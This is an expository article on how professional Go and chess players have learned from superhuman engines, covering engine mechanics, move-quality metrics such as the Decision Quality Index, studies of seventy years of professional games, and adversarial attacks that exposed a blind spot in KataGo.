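# What human players have learned from superhuman Go and chess engines

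## Go, chess and the engines that surpassed human players

Go and chess are two-player board games in which both sides see the whole position and chance plays no part. An engine is a program that evaluates and chooses moves, and it is superhuman if it reliably beats the best human players. A chess engine first beat the reigning world champion in a match in 1997, and a Go engine first beat one of the world's leading professionals in 2016.

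Since 2016, the strongest Go and chess engines have played moves that professionals and grandmasters could not at first explain. The engines won, so the moves were presumably good, and players have had years to study them. What they learned bears on the wider question of whether experts can come to understand an output they could not follow at first, and if so, how and how long it takes. Go and chess suit this question because the rules stay fixed, professional games leave complete records, and anyone can now use an engine to analyze a position from those records.

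### The two games

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones don't move once placed, but a player who completely surrounds enemy stones removes them. The player with more points at the end wins. Under the scoring that Wu (2019) describes in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, each side gets a point for every crossing it occupies or surrounds, and the second player gets compensation called komi, typically 7.5 points.

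In chess each side starts with sixteen pieces on a board of 64 squares, and each kind of piece moves differently. A player wins by checkmate, an attack on the opponent's king that no legal move can stop. Many games between strong players end in a draw.

The opening is the first phase of a game, in which both sides position their pieces. Every game of chess or Go begins from the same position, so the same openings recur and players can memorize them. In Go, much of the opening happens in the corners and follows standard sequences called joseki, long regarded as fair to both sides. In the middle game, when the two sides come into direct conflict, positions seldom repeat and memory helps much less.

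A move's value usually becomes clear sooner in chess than in Go. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, calls chess tactical because the balance can change abruptly when a queen is lost or a king is trapped, and looking a few moves ahead will usually reveal the danger. A Go stone exerts influence until the end of the game, often well beyond any practical look-ahead. Go also offers more choice, with about 250 legal moves in a typical position against about 35 in chess. Programmers also had no good rule of thumb for scoring a Go position, which largely explains why programs took almost twenty years longer to beat the best human players at Go than at chess.

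### How an AlphaZero-type engine works

The chess engines of the 2000s and early 2010s contained a great deal of human chess knowledge. Stockfish, the strongest of them in 2016, examined tens of millions of positions a second. It scored a position by adding up weighted features that a patient reader could look through, such as piece values, king safety and pawn structure.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, built by the London company DeepMind. Its neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each possible move and a number for the expected result. The part that proposes moves is called the policy network and the part that estimates the result is called the value network, though AlphaZero combines them in one network. In Go, where the half point in komi rules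 out a draw, the expected result amounts to a win rate, the estimated chance that a side wins from the position.

These are first impressions, and the engine refines them by tree search, which means looking ahead through possible moves and replies. The method is Monte Carlo tree search. It proceeds in small steps called playouts. Each playout starts from the current position, follows a line of moves until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined, and asks the network to evaluate that position. The program then averages the new value into its estimate for every move along the line. At each fork the playout takes the move c with the highest score, which Wu gives for the Go engine KataGo as

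V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √N / (1 + N(c))

V(c) is the average value found so far in playouts through the move, P(c) is the probability the policy network gives the move, N(c) is the number of playouts through the move, and N is the number of playouts through all the moves from that position. The first term favours moves that have turned out well, and the second favours moves that have a high probability from the policy network but that the search has hardly tried.

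In an invented example with two candidate moves, the policy network gives move A 80 per cent and move B 20 per cent. After ten playouts, the nine through A have an average value of 0.50 and the one through B has a value of 0.55. A scores 0.50 + 1.1 × 0.8 × 3.16 / 10, or about 0.78, and B scores 0.55 + 1.1 × 0.2 × 3.16 / 2, or about 0.90, so the next playout goes to B. If the opponent's replies to B prove harmless, and its average settles at 0.60 while A's stays at 0.50, the formula will have sent roughly 1,270 of 1,600 playouts through B and 330 through A, reversing the policy network's four-to-one ratio in favour of A by nearly the same ratio. The engine plays B because it chooses the move with the most playouts, since a high average, Plaat points out, may rest on only a handful of them.

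The network's estimates come from self-play, in which the program learns from games against itself. The first AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go engine, had a head start from people: Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* (2016) reports that its policy network began with 30 million positions from 160,000 human games. Its successor AlphaGo Zero, the subject of Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues' *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started from random moves and used no human games at all. The program plays both sides, choosing each move by search, and after each game it has two kinds of evidence: the result z, and for every position the shares π in which the search divided its playouts among the moves. Training adjusts the network to make this quantity small:

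(z − v)² − π · log p

The first part shrinks the gap between the predicted result v and the actual one. The second pulls the raw move probabilities p towards the shares from the search. A further term keeps the network's parameters from growing too large. A better network improves the search, which then gives the network better targets. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by 100 games to none.

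### Why the verdict comes before the reason

This training needs only results and playout counts. The program never has to put a reason into words or use an idea that a human player would recognise. Scientific American contrasts AlphaGo with Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine of the 1990s. Deep Blue's programmers wrote its evaluation explicitly and could add rules to it, whereas AlphaGo's knowledge is implicit in the weights of its networks.

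Much of the reason for a move may lie in the engine's search rather than its network. Silver and colleagues measured AlphaGo Zero with and without search on the Elo scale, which derives relative strength from results and on which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The network alone reached 3,055, and the engine with search reached 5,185. The justification for a move at the higher level is therefore partly a tree of thousands of continuations, and no single line need be decisive. A person who asks why the move is good wants a much shorter explanation, which someone has to find.

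Evidence that an engine's move is good can accumulate quickly. A single win proves little about the move, since a superhuman engine could win despite a mistake, but an engine can search the position for longer or play it out many times. The move's benefit may come late in the game. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, recalls that commentators first thought AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol was a mistake, and that the stone proved to be in the right place about a hundred moves later.

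### From match results to programs that anyone can run

How much players could learn from an engine depended on what its builders let them see. Deep Blue lost to the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1996 and won the rematch in 1997 by 3½ points to 2½. Spectators had the result and the moves of the games, but IBM retired the machine soon afterwards, so players could not try their own positions on it. Other chess engines kept improving, and one of them, Stockfish, is open source. By the time AlphaZero appeared, chess players had long been using superhuman programs to evaluate positions, though those programs were handcrafted.

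AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul between 9 and 15 March 2016, and the game records were made public. CWI, the Dutch research institute for mathematics and computer science, lists these and later published games on its page *AlphaGo*. Between 29 December 2016 and 4 January 2017, an improved version won all 60 of the fast online games it played under the names Magist and Master, many of them against leading professionals. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the world number one, 3–0.

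Hassabis and Silver (2017) then announced in *AlphaGo's next move* that DeepMind was retiring AlphaGo from competition, and released 50 games it had played against itself. Shi Yue, a former world champion, said they were "like nothing I've ever seen before". The published material still contained only moves, so professionals could see where AlphaGo had played but not which alternatives its search had rejected, or what would have happened after a different reply.

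In December 2017 DeepMind released a Go teaching tool based on AlphaGo. According to SiliconANGLE's *Learn Go tips from Google DeepMind’s champion AI, AlphaGo* (2017), it covered the 6,000 most popular opening sequences and gave AlphaGo's win rates for the moves in them. The collection was fixed, so players could not use it to look up other sequences.

The Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto released Leela Zero, an open-source version of the engine in the AlphaGo Zero paper, on 25 October 2017, days after the paper came out. He first published the code without a trained network, and the project estimated that an ordinary computer would need about 1,700 years to train one as good as DeepMind's. Volunteers pooled their machines to do the work. Training only began in October 2017, so Go players did not yet have a superhuman engine they could consult at home.

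Once the Go engine Leela Zero became strong, players could explore positions with it, not just study game records. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) describes the study tools built around it, such as Lizzie, which show several candidate moves with a win rate for each. A player who disagrees can try another move and see how the engine answers and how far the win rate falls. The paper calls this access to the engine's reasoning process, but the tool shows only continuations and numbers, so players have to work out the reasons themselves. The paper traces most of the improvement it measured in professionals' moves to this period, and little of it to AlphaGo's games.

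DeepMind introduced AlphaZero in December 2017 in a paper that gave a match result against Stockfish, 28 wins and 72 draws, and a few sample games. A year later, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) reported in *AlphaZero* a longer match of 1,000 games, of which AlphaZero won 155 and lost six, and offered 210 chess games for download. DeepMind did not release the program, so chess players who wanted to use an engine of this type turned to Leela Chess Zero, which volunteers had begun training in early 2018 using code from Leela Zero.

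KataGo followed in February 2019. Wu published the code and networks that were already superhuman, after a main training run of 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors. KataGo also predicts the final score and who will own each intersection on the board, so a player can see how many points a move loses as well as how much it lowers the win rate.

### Three grades of learning

On 26 May 2017, during the event at which AlphaGo played Ke Jie, five Chinese professionals played one game against it as a team. According to CWI's page, they tried a tricky move near the end that might have gained them a point or two, and AlphaGo's reply gave them much more. AlphaGo was so far ahead that the loss made no difference. It maximises its chance of winning and ignores the margin, which explains a reply that a human player might have called a blunder. According to Scientific American, it would choose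 a 90 per cent chance of winning by two stones over an 85 per cent chance of winning by fifty.

A player could learn from that reply in three ways. Imitation means repeating the engine's move, and giving up the same points, when the same position comes up. Transfer means choosing well in positions the player has never seen, such as by giving up a sensible number of points for safety when well ahead in a very different game. Explanation means stating a reason that holds up when tested, in this case that points beyond the winning margin are worth nothing to AlphaGo.

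Imitation and transfer require different evidence. Game records can establish imitation if a move that was rare before an engine played it later becomes common in the same pattern, but they cannot show whether the players who copied the move understood it. To show transfer, a researcher needs to test players on positions they cannot have memorised, from the middle game or from new puzzles, and compare their results with their own earlier results or with those of players who had no engine. Good opening play is weaker evidence because memory helps most in that part of the game.

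Explanation is the hardest to establish, since a fluent account of a move may be wrong, and a strong player may choose well by feel without being able to explain why. A correct explanation must predict in which positions the engine will stop playing the move. If AlphaGo gave the points away because it was far ahead, it should defend them when players change the position elsewhere on the board to make the game close. That reason was easy to find because the programmers had chosen what AlphaGo should maximise. For most puzzling moves, nobody wrote the reason into the program, so a player who thinks of one has to test it on altered positions. Nobody outside DeepMind could run such a test on AlphaGo when players had only its game records, but with KataGo it takes a few minutes.

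## How an engine grades a human move, and how far the grade can be trusted

Most professionals began studying with strong engines within a few years of one another, which makes any improvement hard to see in their results. An Elo rating depends only on games against other rated players. If player A has the rating R_A and player B the rating R_B, the standard formula gives A an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

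A player's expected score depends only on the difference between the two players' ratings. If a year with an engine makes both players stronger by the same amount, the favourite will keep scoring as before and neither rating will change, even if both could now easily beat the players they were a year ago.

Ratings can also drift when a group plays only among itself. The volunteers who train KataGo rate its networks from more than two million games, and warn that the ratings may be mildly inflated because the networks play only each other. Researchers need a standard outside the group to detect an improvement that everybody shares. A superhuman engine can provide one because it grades a move from 1985 the same way as a move from 2020.

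### The Human-AI Gap and the Decision Quality Index

Shin and colleagues proposed the Human-AI Gap in 2020. For each position in a game record, the engine picks the move it would play. It then estimates the player's win rate after that move and after the move the player actually made:

Human-AI Gap = V(position after the engine's move) − V(position after the human's move)

V is the engine's win rate for the player who made the move. If the engine's move leaves that player with 54 per cent and the human's move leaves 51 per cent, the gap is 3 percentage points. In 2023 Shin, Kim and colleagues, in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, turned the same quantity round so that higher means better:

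Decision Quality Index = 100 − (win rate after the engine's move − win rate after the human's move)

The move in the example has an index of 97 because it left the player with a win rate of 51 per cent, 3 points below the best available. The index measures this gap, not the chance of winning. The difference matters because players often have to choose in bad positions. A player who can get a win rate of at most 12 per cent and plays a move that leaves 11 has a gap of only 1, although the game is probably lost.

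The 2020 paper used Leela Zero to grade about 1.36 million moves by Korean professionals. The median gap was 1.68 points, but a minority of serious mistakes pulled the mean up to 3.49. A quarter of the moves lost less than 0.39 points and another quarter lost more than 4.51. The choice of average matters because a player who stops making blunders but otherwise plays as before will improve the mean and leave the median almost unchanged. The 2020 paper averaged each player's gaps by month, while the 2023 paper, which used KataGo, took the median of each player's index.

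The gap also depends on the stage of the game. It is small in the first moves, largest in the middle game and small again near the end. Shin and colleagues suggest that choices become harder as the stones begin to interact, then easier as fewer moves remain. The win-rate scale probably adds to the effect, because once one side is far ahead, a mistake that loses several points of territory hardly changes the chance of winning. A fair comparison between periods therefore has to use the same part of the game.

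An older method, which Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners used for chess players, is to count how often the human and the engine choose the same move. It treats every other move as an equal failure. If the engine's move leaves a 54 per cent chance of winning, a player whose move leaves 53.9 per cent and a player whose move leaves 34 per cent both score zero. In the professional games that Shin and colleagues graded in 2023, about 40 per cent of human moves matched KataGo's choice, so a count would have ignored the differences among the other 60 per cent. The count can also change if the engine searches slightly longer, because that may reverse the order of two almost equally good moves.

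One advantage of the count is that it requires only the engine's first choice to be right, while the gap also requires accurate win rates. But the gap is more useful for separating imitation from transfer, because a player who copies engine moves directly raises the count, and the count gives no credit for a good move that the engine would not have played.

### Winners, losers and a confessed cheat

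If the gap measures the quality of play, winners should have smaller gaps than losers. Shin and colleagues compared nearly 495,000 moves by each group, using only the first 150 moves of each game. They left out later moves because Leela Zero used the Chinese compensation for the second player, which these games did not use, and the mismatch distorts its endgame evaluations. The winners' mean gap was 3.43 and the losers' was 3.88.

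With so many moves, chance can't explain the difference, but it is small. The effect size d, which is the difference between the means divided by the typical spread of the gaps, was 0.084. The paper's rank test implies that a randomly chosen winner's move has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen loser's move about 53 per cent of the time, so one can tell almost nothing about who won from a single move.

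Part of the link also follows from arithmetic. Each side starts near 50 per cent and the winner finishes at 100. If the engine's estimates are consistent with one another, a player's win rate falls only through their own mistakes and rises only through the opponent's, so the loser's gaps must add up to more than the winner's. Each player makes about 75 of the first 150 moves, and 75 times 0.45 is about 34 points, which would put the eventual winner at about 84 per cent by move 150. The comparison therefore confirms that Leela Zero usually had the right player ahead by then, but an engine that misjudged many openings could pass the same test if it corrected itself later.

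The paper's other check used a known case of cheating. In September 2020 a 13-year-old professional consulted an engine during an online tournament game against a leading player, and she confessed two months later. Shin and colleagues graded her first 50 moves in that game and in each of the 51 other games of her professional career. Her mean gap was 1.02 in the cheating game and 2.35 in the others, with an effect size of 0.31. The medians were much closer, at 0.60 and 0.75, so her typical move had improved only a little, and most of the difference came from the absence of bad moves. The spread of her gaps also halved, as one would expect if an engine was helping her avoid bad moves.

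This effect is larger, but it comes from one game by one player, and the researchers knew in advance which game to look at. The gap measures how far a player's moves are from an engine's, so a player who copies an engine should have a small gap. The result shows that the measure responds to engine help, which is useful for catching cheats, but it can't show that the engine's moves were as good as their grades.

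### Grading an engine's pupils with an engine

Every study that uses these measures is open to the objection that professionals train with Leela Zero or KataGo, the same engines researchers use to grade them. Suppose an engine overrates some corner sequence by 2 percentage points. A professional who learns the sequence from that engine will get a better grade each time it comes up, without becoming any stronger.

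The link with winning partly answers this, because the engine does not decide who wins. But the link is between two opponents in the same game, so it doesn't show whether both play better than their predecessors did. It also tests the first 150 moves together, so a biased grade for a fashionable opening could easily go unnoticed. Even the comparison with Korean players whose military service cut them off from engines uses the gap to measure improvement.

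Grading moves with a different engine is a stronger check. The 2020 and 2023 papers both found better play after superhuman engines arrived, although one used Leela Zero and the other KataGo, whose networks came from separate training runs. If players had only picked up one network's quirks, their grades would have risen less under the other. Shin and colleagues also found in 2023 that human moves improved even where they differed from KataGo's first choice, so copying that choice cannot account for the whole rise. But KataGo graded those moves too, and both engines learned by self-play in much the same way, so they may share errors that switching between them won't reveal.

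Researchers can also use an engine to measure something other than move quality. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how strongly the fights in different parts of the board depend on one another. They took KataGo's forecast of who will own each point, added a stone at a random empty point, and recorded which groups of stones and contested areas changed together. They repeated this many times to build a table of link strengths. Their measure of tension was the table's largest eigenvalue, which grows when many parts of the board are tightly linked. It was largely independent of the win rate. They also checked KataGo's ownership forecasts against Leela Zero's.

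Professional games from 2016 onwards had more tension than those from 2000 to 2015, and almost as much as Leela Zero's own games. That supports the view that play really changed, but it doesn't show that play improved, because random moves produced the most tension for most of the game, and beginners' games had more of it than masters'. The rise also began around 2008, well before AlphaGo.

The cleanest way to check an engine's grades is to compare them with perfect play. This is possible for small problems, including chess endings with few pieces, where a computer can work out the correct result of every move. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) describes tests of Leela Chess Zero against perfect endgame play. More training and deeper search both produced more correct moves. In some positions, though, the network had the right move and a short search replaced it with a wrong one, and even the strongest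 network with a deep search got some five-piece endings wrong. Nobody has a perfect solution for the opening or middle game on a full Go board, where most of the disputed moves occur.

### What a win rate means between two people

KataGo's value network learns from self-play, so a win rate of 54 per cent estimates how often KataGo would win from that position against an equally strong copy of itself. The estimate does not account for the two people at the board, who will follow up differently and make different mistakes.

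A match in July 2026 shows how large the difference can be. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, began the deciding game against KataGo with a two-stone head start. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, this put him 18½ points ahead, with a win rate of 99 per cent. Yet KataGo had beaten other professionals overwhelmingly after giving them two stones, and observers had thought Shin would do well to win even one of the three games. He won the deciding game by 11½ points and the match 2–1. The 99 per cent was the win rate KataGo would have had in his position, so it was no guide to Shin's own chances.

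The same caution applies to a gap of 3 points. In the example, the move that leaves 54 per cent may lead to a fight that an engine can handle but a person can't, while the move that leaves 51 keeps the position simple. Cerioli and colleagues found that in balanced positions human error rates rise steadily through the late middle game as fights accumulate, while those of tournament engines seem to stay low. A professional who knows this may sensibly choose the simpler move, and the measure will record it as a mistake. The gap measures how far a move falls short of the engine's standard, not how much it reduces a player's chances against a human opponent.

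### KataGo's blind spot

Everything so far assumes that a superhuman engine is at least roughly right about the positions it grades. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found a kind of position that KataGo badly misjudges. They trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own side of the games, and when it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers started it against early, weak versions of KataGo, moved on to stronger ones, and then let KataGo search more deeply.

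The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. That worked only when KataGo did little or no search, and a simple rule about passing stopped it. The researchers then trained another adversary against the patched version, and it found a much more serious weakness. It lured KataGo into building a large chain of stones that looped around a small enemy group, then surrounded the chain from outside and captured it. KataGo could usually have saved the chain by capturing the small group first, as an amateur would, but it did not respond to the danger until too late.

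At 4,096 playouts per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best humans, but it lost 97 per cent of its games to this strategy. It still lost 72 per cent with ten million playouts per move, which take over an hour on a good home computer. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent as much computation as training KataGo. Amateurs easily beat the adversary.

For most of a lost game, KataGo puts its own win rate above 99 per cent, often until one move before the capture. Since the gap compares a move with the engine's own choice, the same network with the same search would give all of KataGo's losing moves a gap of zero. It might also mark down a human who used a move to save the loop. Large loops are rare in professional games, so this fault can hardly have distorted averages over millions of moves. It is more worrying that the fault went unnoticed for so long. Enthusiasts and professionals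 had been using KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. Self-play is unlikely to expose an error that both sides share. A second engine may not expose it either, because Leela Zero and several other leading programs have the same weakness.

People could learn the adversary's strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's authors, studied the adversary's game records and then played without computer help. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go server. He won even after giving it a head start of nine stones, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. He also beat Leela Zero, and other people later used the method against other engines.

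Pelrine did far more than imitate, because he had to carry out the plan against new replies and different programs. He learned it from records of moves alone, which is all that professionals had of AlphaGo in 2016, so the result is encouraging for anyone who hopes that people can learn from strange machine play. But the task was probably much easier than learning why one AlphaGo opening move is better than another. The plan can be described in a sentence, and it has clearly worked when a huge group is captured. A better opening move may gain only a percentage point or two, and the benefit may never show up at any single point later in the game.

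People can also explain the strategy well enough to predict when it will work, which is when KataGo has to judge chains that loop back on themselves. It is less clear why the network misjudges these chains. KataGo's developer suggested that convolutional networks, which process the board starting from small neighbourhoods, learn a local rule for deciding whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails on large loops. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this by training an engine with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant points directly, and found the same weakness. The researchers now regard self-play training as a likely cause, since a program that plays only copies of itself is unlikely to explore positions that all the copies misjudge.

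### Attempts to repair the judge

In December 2022 KataGo's developer changed its training so that a small share of self-play games, 0.08 per cent at first, started from positions with dangerous loops. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired network, and it began to win again with a slightly different loop.

Tseng and colleagues tried to defeat later versions of KataGo and two defences of their own, the transformer and a KataGo network trained over nine rounds. In each round, an attacker looked for a way to win and KataGo then learned to stop it. The final network beat nearly all the attackers it had trained against but often lost to new ones.

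| Defence | Network | Playouts per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | KataGo, June 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| Training from loop positions | KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Training from loop positions | KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Training from loop positions | KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Modified KataGo, January 2024 | 65,536 | 42% |
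| Transformer network | New engine, January 2024 | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91 per cent came from a different trick, which makes KataGo give away two stones for no reason, after which the rule against repeating a position stops it from recapturing. All the other attacks in the table used loops. To a human the variants look similar and are equally easy to stop, but a network trained to handle one often failed against another. Human experts could carry out several of the new attacks by hand.

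The defences did make attacks harder. One new attacker beat the network from the nine-round training in 81 per cent of games at 512 playouts, but in only 4 per cent at 4,096. Combining convolutional and transformer layers may also help. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* reports that a network with both resisted the original adversary better than a purely convolutional one. Tseng and colleagues describe that design as more robust but still vulnerable.

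KataGo itself moved to transformers in 2026. The first official release to support them came out on 29 July, and the public training run began switching its self-play to them in late August. The project's announcements describe the new networks as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. But greater strength did not protect the older networks from the blind spot, and Tseng and colleagues' transformer engine has it too.

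## Seventy years of professional Go games, before and after AlphaGo

The Decision Quality Index comes from Shin and colleagues' 2023 study, which graded 5,857,513 professional moves from 1950 to 2021. The games came from the commercial archive Games of Go on Disk. KataGo examined 10,000 continuations for each move, or about 58 billion in all.

The study used only the first 60 moves of each game. Professional games last more than 200 moves on average, so this limit leaves out most of the middle game and the whole endgame. Shin, Kim and Kim had found in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that most of the learning from engines was in those first 60 moves.

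### Flat for 66 years, then a rise

The researchers took each player's median index for each year and used these medians to estimate one value per year, with a separate baseline for each player (a player fixed effect). The yearly values therefore track changes within careers. When a strong newcomer replaces a weak veteran, the average grade in the archive rises but the yearly value does not, because the newcomer's strength is included in their own baseline.

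Scores for the quality of professional Go players' moves hardly changed between 1950 and 2016, and then they rose. A Go player who posts as Knotwilg translated a newspaper report of the scores in *AI makes humans better*. They stayed between −0.2 and 0.2 percentage points of win rate per move up to 2015, and averaged 0.7 from 2018 to 2021.

Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* reported that the quality of human decisions stayed fairly uniform for 66 years. Professionals in 2015 could still have played far better than those in 1950, because the player baselines also remove differences between generations. If each generation had started out stronger than the last and then stayed at its level, the line would still be flat. The line does show that players as a group neither improved nor declined much over the years until 2016, when many of them improved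 at about the same time. That break is the study's best evidence that engines made a difference.

A footnote in the study mentions one small exception. The quality of the first ten moves seems to have risen slightly in the 1980s and then fallen back. Shin and colleagues suggest that players may have found better openings but dropped them because, without an engine, they could not tell how good those openings were.

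### How the Novelty Index works

The same study measured how early each game departed from all the earlier games in the archive. Its Novelty Index is 60 minus the number of the first move that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game. A game that departs on move 10 scores 50, and one that departs on move 7 scores 53.

The idea comes from chess, where Chassy and Gobet (2011), in *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, used it to measure players' knowledge of opening theory. They treated a late departure as a sign of knowledge, because strong players remember more theory. The average score rose from 14.3 for the weakest group of players to 18.0 for masters. So an early departure can mean that a player has a new idea or doesn't remember any more theory. Lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain early departures by professionals in 2018, but they may have prepared the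 new move at home with an engine.

The index tends to fall as the archive grows, because each new game has more earlier games to differ from. In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) found that more than half the games in a later edition of the same archive date from after 2007. Despite this growth, the index rose sharply after 2016–17.

But a whole-board sequence can count as novel even when the players follow a well-known pattern in each corner, as long as nobody has combined those patterns in that order before. More than half of the novel moves in the study came before move 10, and by move 21, 99 per cent of games no longer matched any earlier game in the archive.

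Play in the corners became less varied. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tracked the first eight moves played in each quarter of the board. For years the four most popular patterns made up 8 to 13 per cent of the total. Their share rose to 37 per cent after the first public release of a strong Go engine in 2017. A standard measure of concentration, the sum of the squared shares of all patterns, rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, which is equivalent to going from 200 equally common patterns to 20.

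Twenty possible patterns for each of the four corners still allow 160,000 combinations, or about 20,000 if rotations and mirror images are treated as the same, and players can reach most of them in many different orders. Whole games could therefore become more novel even as their corners became more alike.

Beheim's results also suggest a smaller break with tradition than the Novelty Index does. He compared each year's mix of first and second moves with the previous year's. The difference jumped in 2018 and then returned to its pre-AlphaGo level, and no new family of openings appeared. Players in the 1930s had changed their openings far more. Two moves are too few to show most of what engines changed, but moves three to five showed the same pattern.

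### Did novelty improve the moves?

The study's title attributes the better decisions to increased novelty. The evidence for this is a regression, a statistical model that estimates how much each of several factors adds to or subtracts from the index of a move:

index = 0.598 × after − 0.608 × novel + 0.515 × (after × novel) + baselines for the player and the move number

"After" is 1 for moves played after superhuman engines arrived and 0 for earlier moves. "Novel" is 1 for the first move in each game that departs from all earlier games in the archive, and 0 for every other move. The last coefficient, the interaction, applies only to novel moves played after the engines arrived. The estimates are precise, with standard errors of about 0.02 or less.

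The table sets an ordinary move from before the engines at zero and gives the other cases relative to it.

| | Before engines | After engines | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary move | 0 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| Novel move | −0.608 | 0.505 | 1.113 |

Novel moves improved almost twice as much as ordinary ones, which is the finding behind the title. Before engines, the move that departed from known play was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves by the same player at the same stage. Afterwards it was still 0.09 points worse. Scientific American reported that novel moves had come to contribute more to decision quality than known moves, but this is true only of the improvement in quality.

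Novel moves are also rare. The model flags one move per game, or about one in 60. The average rise over all moves is therefore

(59/60) × 0.598 + (1/60) × 1.113 ≈ 0.606

and the flagged moves supply 0.019 of it, about 3 per cent. If they had improved only as much as ordinary moves, the average rise would have been 0.598 instead of 0.606. Nearly all the gain came from moves that the model counts as ordinary.

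Novelty could still have helped indirectly, since most of these ordinary moves come after the novel one, in positions that are also new. An early novel move might lead to positions that players handle better, or make them think for themselves sooner. The regression doesn't test this, because it doesn't compare the later moves of games that departed early from the archive with those of games that departed late.

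It is also possible that engines raised quality and novelty separately, and that novelty did not cause the improvement. A contributor to Knotwilg's thread argues that players experiment more because they can check with an engine afterwards whether an idea was sound, even if they lost the game. This would explain why the penalty for novel moves almost disappeared, because a player who has tried a move at home knows how good it is before playing it in a tournament.

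Shin and colleagues are more cautious in the text than in the title. They write that novel moves "may have improved" decisions, and list as an open question whether engines increased novelty and thereby quality. Some later accounts omit this caution. For example, in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Lanctot, one of AlphaGo's developers, cites the study as showing that human players improved because of superhuman engines' creative moves.

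### Five tests of memorisation

Another possible explanation for the improvement is that players were only imitating the engine. They may have memorised its opening sequences, or its best move in each likely position, without learning anything that would help them in other positions. Shin and colleagues tested this in five ways.

They first looked at moves that differed from KataGo's first choice, which had improved about as much as moves in general. But a player can learn a move from an engine even if it isn't KataGo's first choice. In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, a September 2025 reply to the study, a competitive Go player writing as tuesdaybornwhale says that early in a game there are almost always more than ten moves that engines rate as practically equal, and that strong players know many of them. If a player memorises the engine's third choice and plays it, the move will get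 an excellent grade but still count as differing from the engine.

To examine the later part of the opening, the researchers split the 60 moves into groups of ten. They found improvement up to move 50 but report none for moves 51 to 60. Since 99 per cent of games are unique by move 21, nobody could have memorised the right move for the whole position after that. The improvement after move 21 therefore can't have come from reciting whole games, but it could have come from reciting corner patterns, which can easily begin that late if the players have left a corner alone until then.

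In the third test, the researchers graded only the moves played directly after an opponent had departed from KataGo's first choice, because players who rely on a memorised line should struggle when the opponent leaves it. These moves had improved too. However, an opponent's departure need not create an unfamiliar problem. In the study's example, Black and White each take a corner as KataGo would, Black departs from KataGo's choice by taking a third corner, and White replies in the fourth, which is about the most familiar move in Go.

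The other two tests concern novelty. In one, the researchers counted only the novel moves that differed from KataGo's first choice. Novelty still rose after 2016, so players making KataGo's first-choice moves did not account for all of the rise. This test has the same weakness as the one for quality, because it counts the engine's second or third choice as the player's own idea.

Finally, the researchers had an engine play against itself and added 600,000 of its moves to the archive, dated just before superhuman engines arrived. A professional who later replayed one of these sequences would no longer get credit for novelty. The trend hardly changed, which is good evidence that players weren't replaying those particular games from the beginning. But 600,000 moves make only 10,000 games of 60 moves, and twenty corner patterns can be combined across the four corners in more ways than that. A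 professional could play engine patterns in all four corners and still produce a sequence missing from the enlarged archive.

All five tests are therefore weak against the kind of memorisation that Go players practise. tuesdaybornwhale explains that nobody memorises whole boards in Go. Players learn local sequences, which hardly affect one another in the opening. One of his own practice games became novel on move 7 when compared with a database of 80,000 games, yet through move 36 both players had made only moves they had memorised in their local setting.

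A better test would look for novelty in each corner separately and grade only the moves where the local pattern was new. It could also grade the choice between patterns. Two sequences may both be fair in isolation, but only one may suit the stones in the neighbouring corner, and a player who chooses correctly in an unfamiliar combination is doing more than recalling memorised sequences. Some of the improvement between moves 21 and 50 may well come from such choices. The study shows that players did not simply replay engine games, and its results are compatible with transfer but don't establish it.

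Two findings by other researchers make local imitation more plausible. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) graded 749,190 professional moves and found that better play was associated with closer agreement with the engine's suggestions. In the study of corner patterns, Choi and colleagues found that professionals now spend less time on these patterns and more on the later part of the game, where they can't prepare, as one would expect if they knew the patterns by heart.

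Even without explanations, though, players might learn more than which moves to copy. In an essay on the improvement, Karlsson suggests that players may have got better just by seeing many specific engine moves, without the general principles that human teachers use. He compares them to the young chess grandmasters who got strong by playing online speed chess for ten hours or more a day. Such training could help players in new positions even if they can't say what they have learned. Karlsson isn't sure he believes this explanation, and the archive can't settle the question because it records moves but not how players studied.

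### How much stronger did players become?

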